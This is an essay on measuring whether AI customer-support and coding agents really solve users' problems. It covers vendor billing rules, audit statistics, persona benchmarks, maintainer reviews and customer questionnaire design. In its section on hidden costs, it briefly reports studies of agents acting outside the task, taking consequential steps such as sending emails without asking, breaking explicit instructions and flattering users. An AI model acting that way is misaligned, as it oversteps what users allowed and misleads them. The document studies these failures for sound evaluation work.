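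Zendesk's review is better than relying on the customer's silence alone. Under its earlier definition of an automated resolution, the AI evaluation had to confirm only that the agent's response was relevant. The tiers Zendesk introduced on May 18, 2026 require the model to find that the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Quiet conversations that fail this review become "contained" resolutions, which don't count against the buyer's allowance. In an April 2026 article, Zendesk criticised vendors that bill for timed-out chats, giving the example of a customer who asks about her refund's status, is told only that refunds take five to seven business days, and leaves. A language model can detect that the agent never answered her question. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar rule, under which a language model must judge the conversation resolved.

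Salesforce's rule counts more conversations as resolved than its marketing suggests. When it launched the Help Agent, Salesforce promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". But under the rule Raje described, a customer who exchanges a few messages with the agent and leaves without giving feedback counts as resolved, even if she is unhappy. Asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje told Martin that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next". In a dispute, Salesforce can provide transcripts and session counts. These help a buyer show that Salesforce misapplied the rule, but not that the rule, applied correctly, counted an unsolved problem as resolved.

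### A customer's complaint about assumed resolutions

In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, bosbeest (2025), a user of Intercom's forum, complains in detail about Fin's rule. The user's company supplies photo equipment to museums, theme parks and event venues. When the equipment fails, visitors are left queuing and the venue needs help fast. The company's staff sometimes saw Fin give a venue wrong instructions and corrected them at once. Because the venue had not yet asked for a human, Intercom counted the conversation as resolved by Fin and charged for it. To avoid the charge, the staff would have had to let the venue try the wrong instructions first. During a server outage, the company paid about $1 for each customer its staff answered.

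According to bosbeest, Intercom designed the rule this way because a business could otherwise avoid paying by stepping in after every correct answer. Intercom's staff first suggested improving Fin's instructions and the documents it uses, and later switching Fin off during outages. On May 21, 2025, the company announced at a product event that a reply from a human colleague would cancel the charge.

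Six days later, bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, welcomed the new billing rule but complained that the dashboard was still wrong. Over four weeks, Fin had taken part in 40 conversations and marked 16 as resolved, a rate of 40%. By bosbeest's reading, Fin had not solved 9 of those 16. That leaves 7 real resolutions, or 17.5% of the 40 conversations (the post gives 12.5%, which doesn't match its counts). Intercom replied that its announcement had been a mistake and that a colleague's reply would not cancel the charge.

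The published rules still work this way. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that if a human colleague joins after Fin has answered, the business pays unless the customer has asked for more help. Even if the customer asks for a human, Fin bills the conversation as resolved when the business has set Fin to collect information before a handover and the customer stops replying without supplying it. Fin doesn't charge when its last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replied.

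Definitions can also widen over time. According to My AskAI's *Resolution-based pricing, explained*, Intercom switched in late 2025 from charging per "resolution" to charging per "outcome", which includes conversations that Fin hands to a human because the business configured it to. These handovers may be useful, but a buyer counting the problems the agent solved should exclude them.

### Auditing the check

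The count by bosbeest was a small audit. It covered only chats that had passed, so it could reveal false passes but not false failures, where the agent solved the problem but the check failed the chat. For example, the shop's check might fail a chat in which a customer got her refund and then asked for a human about an unrelated order. A full audit needs a random sample of all chats, including those that failed.

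The auditors should first agree on what counts as solved, which cases they will settle from records, and which they will settle by asking the customer. If they read only the transcripts, they would mark the coat refund as solved, just as a language model would, and the audit would overstate the check's accuracy. They also have to wait for the results, which takes at least a week for refunds.

The auditors should not know which chats passed, since that could sway them. Vatanparvar and colleagues hid the graders' scores from the clinicians for this reason. Two auditors should independently judge some of the same chats, so the shop can see how often they disagree. Nobody will be able to settle a few of the chats, probably. The shop can calculate the results once with these chats counted as solved and once as unsolved, and report both.

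Suppose the shop audits 400 random conversations and finds the following:

| | Solved | Unsolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passed | 207 | 73 | 280 |
| Check failed | 11 | 109 | 120 |
| Total | 218 | 182 | 400 |

Sensitivity is the share of solved chats that the check passes, here 207 out of 218, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of unsolved chats that the check fails, here 109 out of 182, or 0.60. These figures are invented, but a rule based partly on silence could easily produce this pattern. Customers with solved problems rarely ask for a human, so most of their chats pass, but many customers with unsolved problems don't ask either.

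The shop might prefer to audit 200 passes and 200 failures, to learn more about the failures. It would then have to weight the results, because each audited pass would represent 35 conversations and each audited failure only 15. At the same error rates, the auditors would find about 52 unsolved chats among the passes and 182 among the failures. Specificity would appear to be 182 out of 234, or 0.78, without weights, but is 2,730 out of 4,550, or 0.60, once the results are weighted. Published figures for graders can have the same problem. Vatanparvar and colleagues deliberately favoured very high and very low scores when choosing their 75 conversations, so their agreement figures may not hold for an ordinary month of chats.

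### Correcting the resolution rate

Once the shop knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the 70% on its dashboard. The chats that pass are a mixture of solved chats that the check rightly passed and unsolved chats that it wrongly passed. If t is the true share of solved chats, s is sensitivity and c is specificity, the pass rate r is

r = t × s + (1 − t) × (1 − c)

The shop knows everything here except t. Solving for it gives

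t = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.55, or 54.5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that misses some cases and flags some healthy people.

The agent solved the problem in about 5,455 conversations and failed to solve it in about 4,545. The check passed 95% of the solved conversations, about 5,182, and 40% of the unsolved ones, about 1,818, for the total of 7,000 on the dashboard. At $0.99 per passed conversation, the shop would pay $6,930 for the month, including about $1,800 for unsolved conversations. That works out to $1.34 for each solved conversation the vendor billed. At $2 each, the bill would be $14,000, including about $3,640 for unsolved conversations, or $2.70 for each solved conversation billed.

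A poor check also understates improvement. Because the correction's denominator is 0.55, a real gain of 10 percentage points would raise the dashboard figure by only 5.5. If sensitivity and specificity added up to exactly 1, the check would pass solved and unsolved chats at the same rate, and no formula could recover the true share of solved chats from its results. With a specificity of 0.60, the check passes 40% of unsolved chats, so even an agent that solved nothing would have a pass rate of about 40%. If the dashboard showed 35%, the formula would give a negative number, which would be a sign that the shop's audit figures are wrong or out of date.

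### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The dashboard covers all 10,000 conversations, so chance has little effect on the 70%. The audit is much smaller, and its errors carry through to the corrected rate. A standard approximation for the variance of t, which is the square of its standard error, is

[r(1 − r)/N + t² × s(1 − s)/a + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/b] / (s + c − 1)²

where N is the number of conversations on the dashboard, and a and b are the numbers of solved and unsolved chats in the audit. With N = 10,000, a = 218 and b = 182, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points. The 95% interval, roughly two standard errors on each side, runs from 48% to 61%. An audit of only 100 chats would give an interval of about 41% to 68%, too wide to tell whether the agent solves most of its conversations.

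About three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty in specificity. A specificity of 0.50 instead of 0.60 would lower the corrected rate to 44%, and one of 0.70 would raise it to 62%. So the auditors should take particular care with unsolved chats that look solved, like the coat refund.

For the month of the audit, the shop can get a more precise answer without the formula. Of all chats that month, 70% passed, and the auditors found that 207 of the 280 passes they checked and 11 of the 120 failures were solved. The estimated share of chats solved is therefore 0.70 × 207/280 + 0.30 × 11/120, which is again 54.5%, but with a margin of only about 4 points either way. The shop can also estimate from the audit that roughly 1,450 to 2,200 of the 7,000 chats that passed were unsolved.

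The formula is more useful in later months, when the shop has a new pass rate but no new audit. The proportion of passes that are really solved changes whenever the agent gets better or worse, but sensitivity and specificity can stay the same if the mix of requests and customers' behaviour do. If either changes, correcting with the old audit can give the wrong result. Suppose an update makes the option to reach a human harder to find, so more customers with unsolved problems give up quietly. If specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.47 and the agent solves no more problems than before, the pass rate on the dashboard rises from 70% to 76%. Correcting the new figure with the old audit gives 65%, an apparent gain of more than 10 points over the earlier corrected rate. A new audit after each major change to the agent, its instructions or the resolution rule would detect the drop in specificity.

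## Testing whether completed tasks served the people who asked

An accurate check can still pass work the customer didn't want, because it compares the result with what somebody wrote down. Suppose a customer types "I'd like to return this coat" because she needs a larger size. The agent refunds her $60, and the ledger shows that the money arrived. Her chat correctly passes the check, but she wanted an exchange and still has no coat that fits.

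The shop's auditors would also miss this if they defined "solved" as a refund that arrived. To find such cases, an evaluator has to ask whether the person who made the request, or an expert on their behalf, would accept the result.

### The same task in different people's words

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents that operate a web browser serve different people who want the same thing. Its 74 tasks come from two existing benchmarks. In 38, the agent has to find information on live websites, and in 36 it has to act on a replica of a real site, for example by sending an email or booking a stay. The benchmark also has 44 personas, one for each combination of 11 subject areas and four groups: experts, older adults, young adults and people working to a deadline.

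The language model GPT-5.6-terra played the personas. It received a persona's profile and the original instruction, then asked for the task as that person might. The agent saw only this request and the answers to any questions it asked. Nine models each attempted every task five times, once from the original instruction and once for each of four personas, for a total of 3,330 runs. After each run, GPT-5.6-terra, still in character, rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5.

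On average, the agent met 68.9% of the original requirements when given the original instruction and 44.1% when given the personas' requests.

| Who asked | Average completion | Top rating when the agent met every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.689 | 84.1% |
| Experts | 0.504 | 57.1% |
| People with a deadline | 0.445 | 54.9% |
| Young adults | 0.414 | 76.3% |
| Older adults | 0.402 | 64.0% |

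Every model lost between 28% and 45% of its score, and the ranking depended on who was asking. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked second of nine on the original instructions but seventh on older adults' requests. A company with many older customers could therefore pick the wrong model if it relied on the usual test.

Part of the drop comes from the scoring rather than from agent failure, because the checker judged every run against the original instruction, which the agent never saw. One original task named three businesses, but the older persona asked only for a gym nearby. The agent found a different gym, which satisfied the persona but met none of the checker's requirements.

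To explain the losses, Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 persona runs that scored lower than the same model had scored on the original instruction. They gave each run one main cause:

- Done wrong (59.9%): the user stated the requirements, and the agent worked on them but still missed at least one.
- Unsaid (17.1%): the agent missed only requirements that the user never mentioned.
- Stopped on request (11.2%): the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, so the agent rightly stopped before the final step, and the checker scored a failure.
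- Stopped unprompted (9.7%): the agent ended before the final step on its own.
- Ignored (2.1%): the user stated a requirement and the agent never took it up.

These percentages count runs, so a run that lost a tenth of a point counts as much as one that lost its whole score. The causes also varied by group. Requested stops made up 20.2% of experts' losses but 3.5% of young adults', while unstated requirements made up 22.9% of older adults' losses but 6.2% of experts'.

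Meeting every requirement didn't guarantee a satisfied persona either. Of the 646 persona runs that met them all, 62.7% received the top rating and 25.9% received 3 or lower. With the original instructions, 9.5% of the runs that met every requirement received 3 or lower.

All of these ratings come from a model playing the user, so they can't show how satisfied real people would be. Two human annotators rated 990 of the results. Each matched the model's rating exactly about 37% of the time and came within one point of it nearly 80% of the time. In one task, an older persona asked for a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer to a freelancer. Two agents prepared the offer and stopped, and the simulated user gave one a 5 and the other a 2. The model also rated the original requests without any profile, so some of the difference in ratings may come from the personas it played.

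The causes are uncertain too. The two annotators' agreement with the automated judge was low on whether a user had stated a requirement (kappa of 0.47 and 0.20) but much higher on whether the agent had met one (0.72 and 0.75). The fall in completion is therefore the best supported of the three results.

### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes its tests

In open-source software, expert maintainers review every proposed change to a project, called a pull request, and merge the ones they want into the main code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' decisions with the results of automated tests. The tests come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that users reported to open-source projects.

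METR recruited four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 pull requests written by five AI models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest from late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They decided whether they would merge it and, if not, gave the main reason.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. This adjustment narrowed the average gap between test scores and acceptance rates from 35 percentage points to 24, but the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

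Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed an error. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only this second group shows that maintainers can reject a change even when the tests are accurate. Claude Opus 4 passed review hardly more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were of this milder kind.

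METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes after a maintainer comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The models are also old now. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advises against using the benchmark because it is increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen its problems in training.

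A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, includes the maintainers' standards in its grading. *Introducing FrontierCode*, by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and defined what "mergeable" means there. They spent over 40 hours on each task. The grading combines tests with weighted criteria, and a solution that fails any "blocker" criterion scores zero, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains.

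Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, puts more weight on what it calls thoroughness, meaning criteria that the user didn't ask for but that a good engineer would infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if the user reports a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

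Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Grok 4.7 47.6% on the previous version, so the gap between them grew from 7 points to 17 on the new one. The new tasks are also larger, so thoroughness may explain only part of the wider gap. A solution that clears the blockers earns partial credit for the other criteria it meets, so a score of 49.1% does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the solutions.

Maintainers can also be wrong. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the one the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found cases that the merged code overlooked. In one project, an agent running one of these audits found a security hole.

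### Costs that a completed task can hide

A user may accept a result even though getting it took too much time or money, or caused too much worry. Three studies from 2026 describe these problems, two of them using Reddit posts. Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 posts about agents and found 6,623 reports of an agent handling a task in a way the user didn't expect. They sorted these reports into 23 types and then surveyed 73 experienced users. Ma, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, studied 73,093 posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. They used a language model to label what each poster cared about, whether they got it, and what outcome they described.

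Supervising an agent is part of the burden of using it. Users had got what they cared about in 67.7% of the OpenClaw posts about how well a task went, but in only 29.4% of those about supervising the agent. The second figure suggests that supervision causes complaints of its own. One user, for example, asked how to stop the agent requesting permission for things they had already told it to do. The figure doesn't show how many users find supervision a burden, because people probably write about it mostly when it annoys them.

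Users also have to redo work. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, one participant's agent changed more code than the task required, so the participant discarded the changes and made the intended fix by hand. The participant rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again, so a satisfaction rating would have shown almost nothing about the lost time.

Agents can also waste time and money while appearing to work. The most common type of report on Reddit (15.4%) concerned agents that kept running without making progress. One OpenClaw user found they had been paying for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled.

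In 7.5% of the reports, an agent did work outside the task, and in 4.2% it took a consequential step without asking. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how users react to such steps by having 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. Drafting and sending an email to a professor, using a test account, produced the lowest trust (3.10 out of 5) and the strongest wish for the agent to ask first (4.65). When the agent acted without showing a preview, students regretted having delegated the task even if they rated the result as successful, so checking only whether an email was sent would not detect the problem.

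Lost trust is harder to detect, because people may not stop using the agent. According to Ma and colleagues, OpenClaw users who met repeated failures often kept the agent but asked less of it. That could raise the completion rate, since agents complete a larger share of easy requests.

The Reddit reports are useful for deciding which types of failure to ask users about, but their counts are a poor guide to how common each type is. When Mittal and colleagues showed their 73 participants a description of each type, the types that most participants had experienced were not the ones reported most often on Reddit. Excessive flattery, for example, accounted for 1.3% of the Reddit reports, but 13 of the 16 participants asked about it had experienced it.

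### Reviewing a sample of completed work

The shop can measure these problems by taking a random sample of chats that its agent actually completed and finding out whether each customer would accept the result. Its audit of 400 conversations already provides such a sample in the 207 chats that passed the check and met the auditors' definition of solved.

Customers can review refunds and exchanges themselves, but code or medical advice would need an expert reviewer. The reviewer should see the result alongside the original request and accept it as it is, accept it after repairs, or reject it. The shop should also ask how many minutes the person spent checking, correcting or redoing the work, and add any time its own staff spent.

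Suppose all 207 customers reply, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple. 166 accept the result as it is, 25 have to repair it first, and 16 reject it. The rate of acceptance without repairs is 80%, plus or minus about 5 points. Each audited pass represents 25 conversations, so about 4,150 of the month's 10,000 conversations passed the check and gave customers something they accepted without repairs, compared with the 7,000 shown on the dashboard. If each repair took 20 minutes, about 625 customers a month would spend a total of 208 hours on repairs.

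An acceptance rate of 80% is hard to interpret alone, because people also reject good work. The shop could include some chats that its human staff handled, just as METR included human-written code. If customers accepted 90% of those, and the requests were similar, the agent's acceptance rate would be about 89% of the human staff's.

The shop then has to find out why the other 41 results fell short. The categories that Li and colleagues used work well here because each calls for a different repair:

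| Cause | Example at the shop | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unsaid | She needed a larger coat but asked only to return this one | Have the agent offer an exchange |
| Ignored | She also asked for a return label for some boots, and the agent never mentioned it | Have the agent go through every request before closing the chat |
| Done wrong | She asked for store credit, and the agent refunded her card | Correct the agent's instructions or tools, and add the case to the check |

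If a chat has more than one problem, reviewers should record the earliest, checking first whether the customer stated what she wanted. Two people should sort some of the same chats, as in the audit, because the judges in the persona experiment agreed poorly on that point.

Some chats that failed the check also need review. A customer might ask how much she would get back for the coat and say she will decide tomorrow. If the agent tells her and waits, it has done what she asked, but the chat will fail a check for a refund. The shop should count these chats as successes, or it will push its engineers to build an agent that acts before the customer is ready.

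### How far better specifications can close the gap

A developer could reply that this calls for better specifications and checks, not more questions for customers. If the shop's return form had offered "refund or exchange", the customer with the wrong size would have got her exchange, and the check could have tested for it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lends this some support. It notes that problem descriptions, merged code and tests in open-source projects grew out of long discussions between people, so they don't always match when someone turns them into a benchmark. Part of the gap that evaluators measure therefore comes from badly assembled tasks, which can be fixed.

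The persona experiment only partly supports the reply. Agents did much better when given the full original instruction, and the simulated users were happier with the results. A check based on what each persona had asked for would also have passed the agents that stopped on request. However, in 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the user had stated the requirements and the agent still got something wrong. A fuller specification would have helped those users little, although an accurate check would at least have recorded the failure.

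Getting a fuller specification was also difficult. Li and colleagues reran the persona requests on GPT-6 Astra and gave it each persona's profile. Completion fell slightly on information tasks and showed no clear change on actions. When they instead required the agent to ask at least one question before acting, completion fell from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents often asked about the wrong things. In the main experiment, only 24% of their 609 questions were about something the user had left out.

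This is weak evidence against asking real people, because the simulated users often made up answers that a real customer would know. In the main experiment, 78% of the answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four personas named a year for which the test site had no data.

Cognition's benchmark shows that experts can turn many unstated expectations into criteria. The work takes more than 40 hours per task, which is reasonable for a test that developers will run many times but not for a single customer's request. The shop could still write criteria for expectations that many customers share. If the review found that a tenth of the people who returned clothes had wanted another size, it would be worth adding a question about exchanges, and the next review would show whether it had helped.

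A check can also cover some of the hidden burdens. The shop can set a spending limit, count how often the agent asks for approval, and require it to show an email before sending it. The shop would also have to test whether the agent obeys these rules, since 13.0% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction. It would still have to ask customers how long they spent fixing the agent's work.

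## Writing the questions users will answer

Users can interpret even a simple question about time differently. If the shop asks "How long did this take you?", one customer will count only the six-minute chat, while another will add the hour she spent on hold the day before. The average of their answers would measure neither the length of the chat nor the total time each customer spent. Health researchers have the same problem when they ask about pain and fatigue, so they build a questionnaire from interviews with patients and test it before they rely on its scores.

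The FDA's 2009 guidance sets out the steps for companies that want to use a patient-reported outcome measure to support a claim on a product's label. The company decides what to measure and in whom, drafts questions with patients' help, checks that patients understand them, tests how the scores behave, and revises whatever fails. COSMIN, a research initiative that sets standards for choosing health questionnaires, puts the most weight on the early steps. Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee (2024), in *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0*, list nine properties to check, starting with content validity, which is whether the questions are relevant, complete and understood as intended. If there is strong evidence that a questionnaire fails on content validity, they see no need to check the other eight. In a review they cite, only 27% of 54 questionnaires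 designed for people with diabetes had sufficient content validity.

### Why satisfaction is a different question

In its 2025 guidance, the FDA asks developers to state a "concept of interest", which is what the questionnaire measures, and a "context of use", which includes who answers, when, and what the scores are for. The shop's concept of interest is whether the customer's problem was solved and how much effort that took her. For its context of use, the shop surveys customers about a week after they use the agent, to learn whether the agent is serving them better than before.

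"How satisfied were you?" doesn't measure whether a refund arrived. Friendlier replies from the shop's agent would probably raise satisfaction, but no more refunds would arrive. If the agent checked a card's expiry date before sending money, more refunds would arrive, but the star ratings customers give at the end of the chat would barely change. The FDA advises judging patient questionnaires the same way. If patients' condition has clearly changed and their scores haven't, the questionnaire is either too insensitive or measuring the wrong thing.

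The satisfaction question also leaves the customer to decide whether she is rating the agent, the returns policy or the coat. The FDA accepts a single question for a narrow concept such as pain intensity, but rarely for a broad one such as physical function. One question can cover whether the customer's problem is solved, but not whether she is better off, because that also depends on how much time she lost and whether the agent caused new trouble.

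### What existing chatbot questionnaires measure

The FDA generally prefers an existing questionnaire to a new one if it measures the right concept in the right setting. One candidate for chatbots is the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire, in which users rate 16 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements cover the chatbot's personality, its welcome, how easy it is to use, whether it understands the user, and how it handles errors. The total score ranges from 0 to 100, and earlier studies established 68 as a benchmark.

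Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot*, used it to test a chatbot that turns written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Five experts from one organisation tried the tool for two weeks and gave it an average score of 67.2, almost exactly the benchmark. Yet they reported that long descriptions often produced diagrams of only part of the process, and one expert found that the tool slowed down complex work. Their average score on a separate trust questionnaire was 48.8%. The researchers had to write eight more questions to find out what the experts thought of the diagrams.

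Five people are too few to establish much about the tool, but the scoring explains how a usability score can look acceptable when the work is poor. None of the 16 statements covers whether the user's task got done, and each contributes up to 6.25 points. A chatbot with the worst possible ratings for the usefulness and relevance of its replies, and the best possible ratings on everything else, would score 87.5 out of 100.

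Lauer and colleagues cite studies that validated the usability questionnaire in several settings, and a trust scale that other researchers validated for chatbots. Those studies support using the questionnaires to measure usability and trust, but not to measure what happened after an agent issued a refund. There seems to be no established equivalent of a PROM for the results of an agent's work.

*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a template for planning evaluations of systems in which people and AI work together. It lists effectiveness (whether users achieved their goals, completely and without bad consequences), efficiency (the time and effort this took) and satisfaction as separate measures. Researchers using it also record how they validated their evaluation. The template is a useful checklist, but it doesn't supply the questions for users. The shop could use the usability questionnaire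 when it redesigns its chat window, but it would have to write its own questions about outcomes.

### Drafting with customers

The shop should start by interviewing customers. Before showing them any draft, it should ask open questions, such as what happened after the chat. The FDA sets no minimum number of interviews and cares more about their quality and the variety of people interviewed. It advises developers to continue until new interviews add nothing important. Terwee, Prinsen and colleagues (2018) sought agreement among 159 experts from 21 countries. Their paper, *COSMIN methodology for evaluating the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures*, requires at least seven people for its top rating when a study asks patients about a questionnaire's content. For variety, the shop should include customers who stopped replying and customers who went on to phone, as well as those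 who said thanks.

These interviews might reveal problems that nobody at the shop had thought of. One customer might have called her bank twice to check for the refund. Another might have received the money for the coat and then discovered that the agent had cancelled a second order. If several customers describe a similar problem, the questionnaire should cover it.

The shop should test its draft with cognitive interviews, in which people explain what they take each question to mean and how they arrived at their answer. Suppose one draft question is, "Did our assistant resolve your refund quickly and completely?" A customer whose money arrived in full after three weeks can't answer, because the question covers both speed and completeness. The customer who wanted a larger coat would say yes, since her refund arrived, and would mention that she still has no coat only when asked to explain.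 Replacing "your refund" with "the problem you contacted us about" would let her report that in her answer.

### Five questions for the support agent

The message should remind the customer of the conversation without suggesting how it turned out, for example: "On 3 March you chatted with us about a coat you had returned." It would then ask:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| 1. Is the problem you contacted us about solved now? | Yes, completely; partly; no; I don't know yet |
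| 2. Since that chat, how many times have you had to contact anyone about the same problem? | None; once; twice; three times or more |
| 3. Starting with that chat, about how much time have you spent on this problem? | Under 10 minutes; 10 to 29 minutes; 30 to 59 minutes; 1 hour to just under 2 hours; 2 hours or more |
| 4. Has anything we did during or after that chat caused you a new problem? | No; yes (please tell us what happened); I don't know |
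| 5. If the chat had not been available, what would you most likely have done? | Phoned or emailed the shop; looked for the answer myself; asked someone else; given up; I don't know |

Question 1 asks about the present because people report their current state more accurately than they remember or average over a period. It doesn't ask whether the agent solved the problem, since the customer may not know who did. A customer who hasn't looked at her bank statement can answer "I don't know yet" instead of guessing, though some customers will still be mistaken. The shop doesn't tell her to look because it can check its own ledger, and the FDA counts having to consult records as a burden that can reduce the quality of answers.

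The word "anyone" in Question 2 covers calls to the bank as well as calls to the shop, and it keeps the agent from getting credit for other people's work. If 400 customers answer and 230 say the problem is completely solved, but 30 of those 230 had to contact someone again, then 200 of the 400, or 50%, had their problem solved without further contact.

Question 3 specifies when to start counting, so the answer excludes time spent on hold before the agent was involved. It asks how long the problem took rather than whether it took "too long", because a customer's judgment of "too long" would depend on what they expected.

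Question 4 is separate because the FDA advises measuring a treatment's harms apart from its benefits. The customer whose second order disappeared should be able to report both that her refund arrived and that she has a new problem, because the two could cancel out in a single overall score.

Question 5 is the weakest because it is hypothetical. The FDA recommends against hypothetical questions in clinical trials because patients may describe the condition they would like to be in rather than their actual one. A customer may say she would have phoned when she would have given up. The answers give the shop a rough idea of what the agent replaces, but they shouldn't count towards any score. To find out what people do without the agent, the shop would need a holdout group.

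The right time to ask depends on the request. The agent tells customers to expect a refund within five days, so the shop could ask a week after the chat, when the money should have arrived and customers can still remember a phone call. After a password reset, the shop could ask the next day. If a replacement coat takes a month to arrive, the shop should ask after a week about time spent, and about the outcome once the coat is due. In each case the message should come from someone other than the agent. The FDA warns that patients give worse answers when they think the interviewer expects a particular one, and customers may say yes just to be polite if the agent asks "Have I solved your problem?"

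### Testing the answers

A reliable question gets the same answer twice if nothing has changed. Health researchers usually test this by asking patients whose condition is stable the same question again, once enough time has passed for them to forget their first answers. For this test, the shop should choose requests that have already been settled, because a refund that arrives between the two questionnaires could change the correct answer.

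Suppose 100 such customers answer question 1 a week after the chat and again a week later. Fifty-two say "completely" both times, 36 give some other answer both times, and 12 switch, six in each direction. The two answers agree for 88% of customers, compared with about 51% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.75, above COSMIN's threshold of 0.70.

Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different questions correlate. This makes sense when every question reflects one underlying thing, as questions about walking a block and climbing stairs both reflect mobility. The shop's five questions measure different things, since a customer can get a problem solved but lose three hours doing it. Mokkink and colleagues consider this kind of consistency irrelevant for such questionnaires and content validity even more important. The shop should therefore report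 the answers to each question separately. If it added up the scores, it would have to justify treating, for example, an hour of lost time as equal to a partly solved problem.

A high alpha can also be misleading because, as Terwee and colleagues point out, questions can measure the wrong thing very reliably. Three differently worded questions about satisfaction would probably produce a high alpha, but none of them would reveal a missing refund.

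The shop has an advantage over most clinics in testing validity. Only the patient knows how much her knee hurts, so a clinic usually has no better measure to compare her answer with. But for refunds, the shop can compare the answers to question 1 with the payment ledger. For other requests, it should write down what it expects before it looks at the data, for example that customers with several calls in the phone log will report more contacts and more time spent. COSMIN's standard is that at least 75% of results match such predictions.

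The last test is whether the answers change when the outcome does. Suppose 5% of refunds fail because of expired cards, and the shop fixes that fault. The share of refund customers who report a solved problem should then rise by roughly 5 percentage points, provided the fix causes no new failures and similar customers reply before and after it. If the share doesn't rise and the sample is large enough to show such a change, the shop should find out what customers are thinking of when they answer.

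### How small a change a questionnaire can detect

Clinics often give patients the same questionnaire before and after treatment, and the shop could do something similar with its regular customers. Suppose it develops a longer questionnaire that scores, from 0 to 100, how easy it is to resolve a problem with the shop, and customers complete it before and after the shop introduces a new agent. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary between customers, is 20. The reliability is 0.84, so 16% of the variance is measurement error.

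de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, give the formula for the standard error of measurement, which is the typical size of the error in one person's score:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability) = 20 × √0.16 = 8

The smallest change that the shop can detect in one customer, with 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √2 × 8 ≈ 22 points

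The √2 is there because both the earlier and later scores contain error. If a customer's score rises from 50 to 65, the shop can't rule out that the rise is only measurement error.

Errors largely cancel out in an average. *Minimally important change and smallest detectable change of the OSTRC questionnaire*, a study of injured runners, calculates the figure for a group by dividing the individual figure by the square root of the number of people. For 400 customers, this gives 22/√400, or about 1 point. Real questionnaires also have a large gap between individuals and groups. In *Measuring health-related quality of life in chronic headache*, one patient's score had to improve by at least 21 points before researchers could distinguish the change from error, compared with about 5 points for a group.

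The 1-point figure accounts only for measurement error in customers who answer twice. If the shop compares 400 customers of the old agent with 400 different customers of the new one, differences between customers add to the error. The smallest detectable difference is then 1.96 × 20 × √(2/400), or about 2.8 points. Neither calculation accounts for bias, so a low response rate could still produce the wrong answer.

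A detectable change may be too small for anyone to care about. The minimal important difference is the smallest change that respondents consider worthwhile. *Minimal important change (MIC)* (Terwee, Peipert and colleagues, 2021) calls this the minimal important change and reserves "difference" for comparisons between groups. To estimate it, researchers have at least 100 people complete the questionnaire twice. The second time, they also ask how much things have changed, from "much worse" to "much better". They then look for the change in score that best separates people who report at least a little improvement from everyone else.

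Suppose the shop does this and finds that a gain of 10 points would matter to a customer. The shop couldn't reliably detect that gain in one customer's score, because any change below 22 points could be error. With the same spread of scores, reliability would have to be about 0.97 to make a 10-point change detectable. The questionnaire is therefore unsuitable for deciding whether the new agent helped a particular customer, but the shop could easily detect a 10-point gain in the average score of 400 customers.

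An average gain of 2 points is harder to interpret, because every customer might have gained 2 points, which few would notice, or a fifth of them might have gained 10 and the rest nothing. The shop could count how many customers gained at least 10, but even if nothing had changed, measurement error in this questionnaire would make about 19% appear to do so. The shop would therefore have to compare the share of customers who gained at least 10 with the same share among similar customers who kept the old agent.

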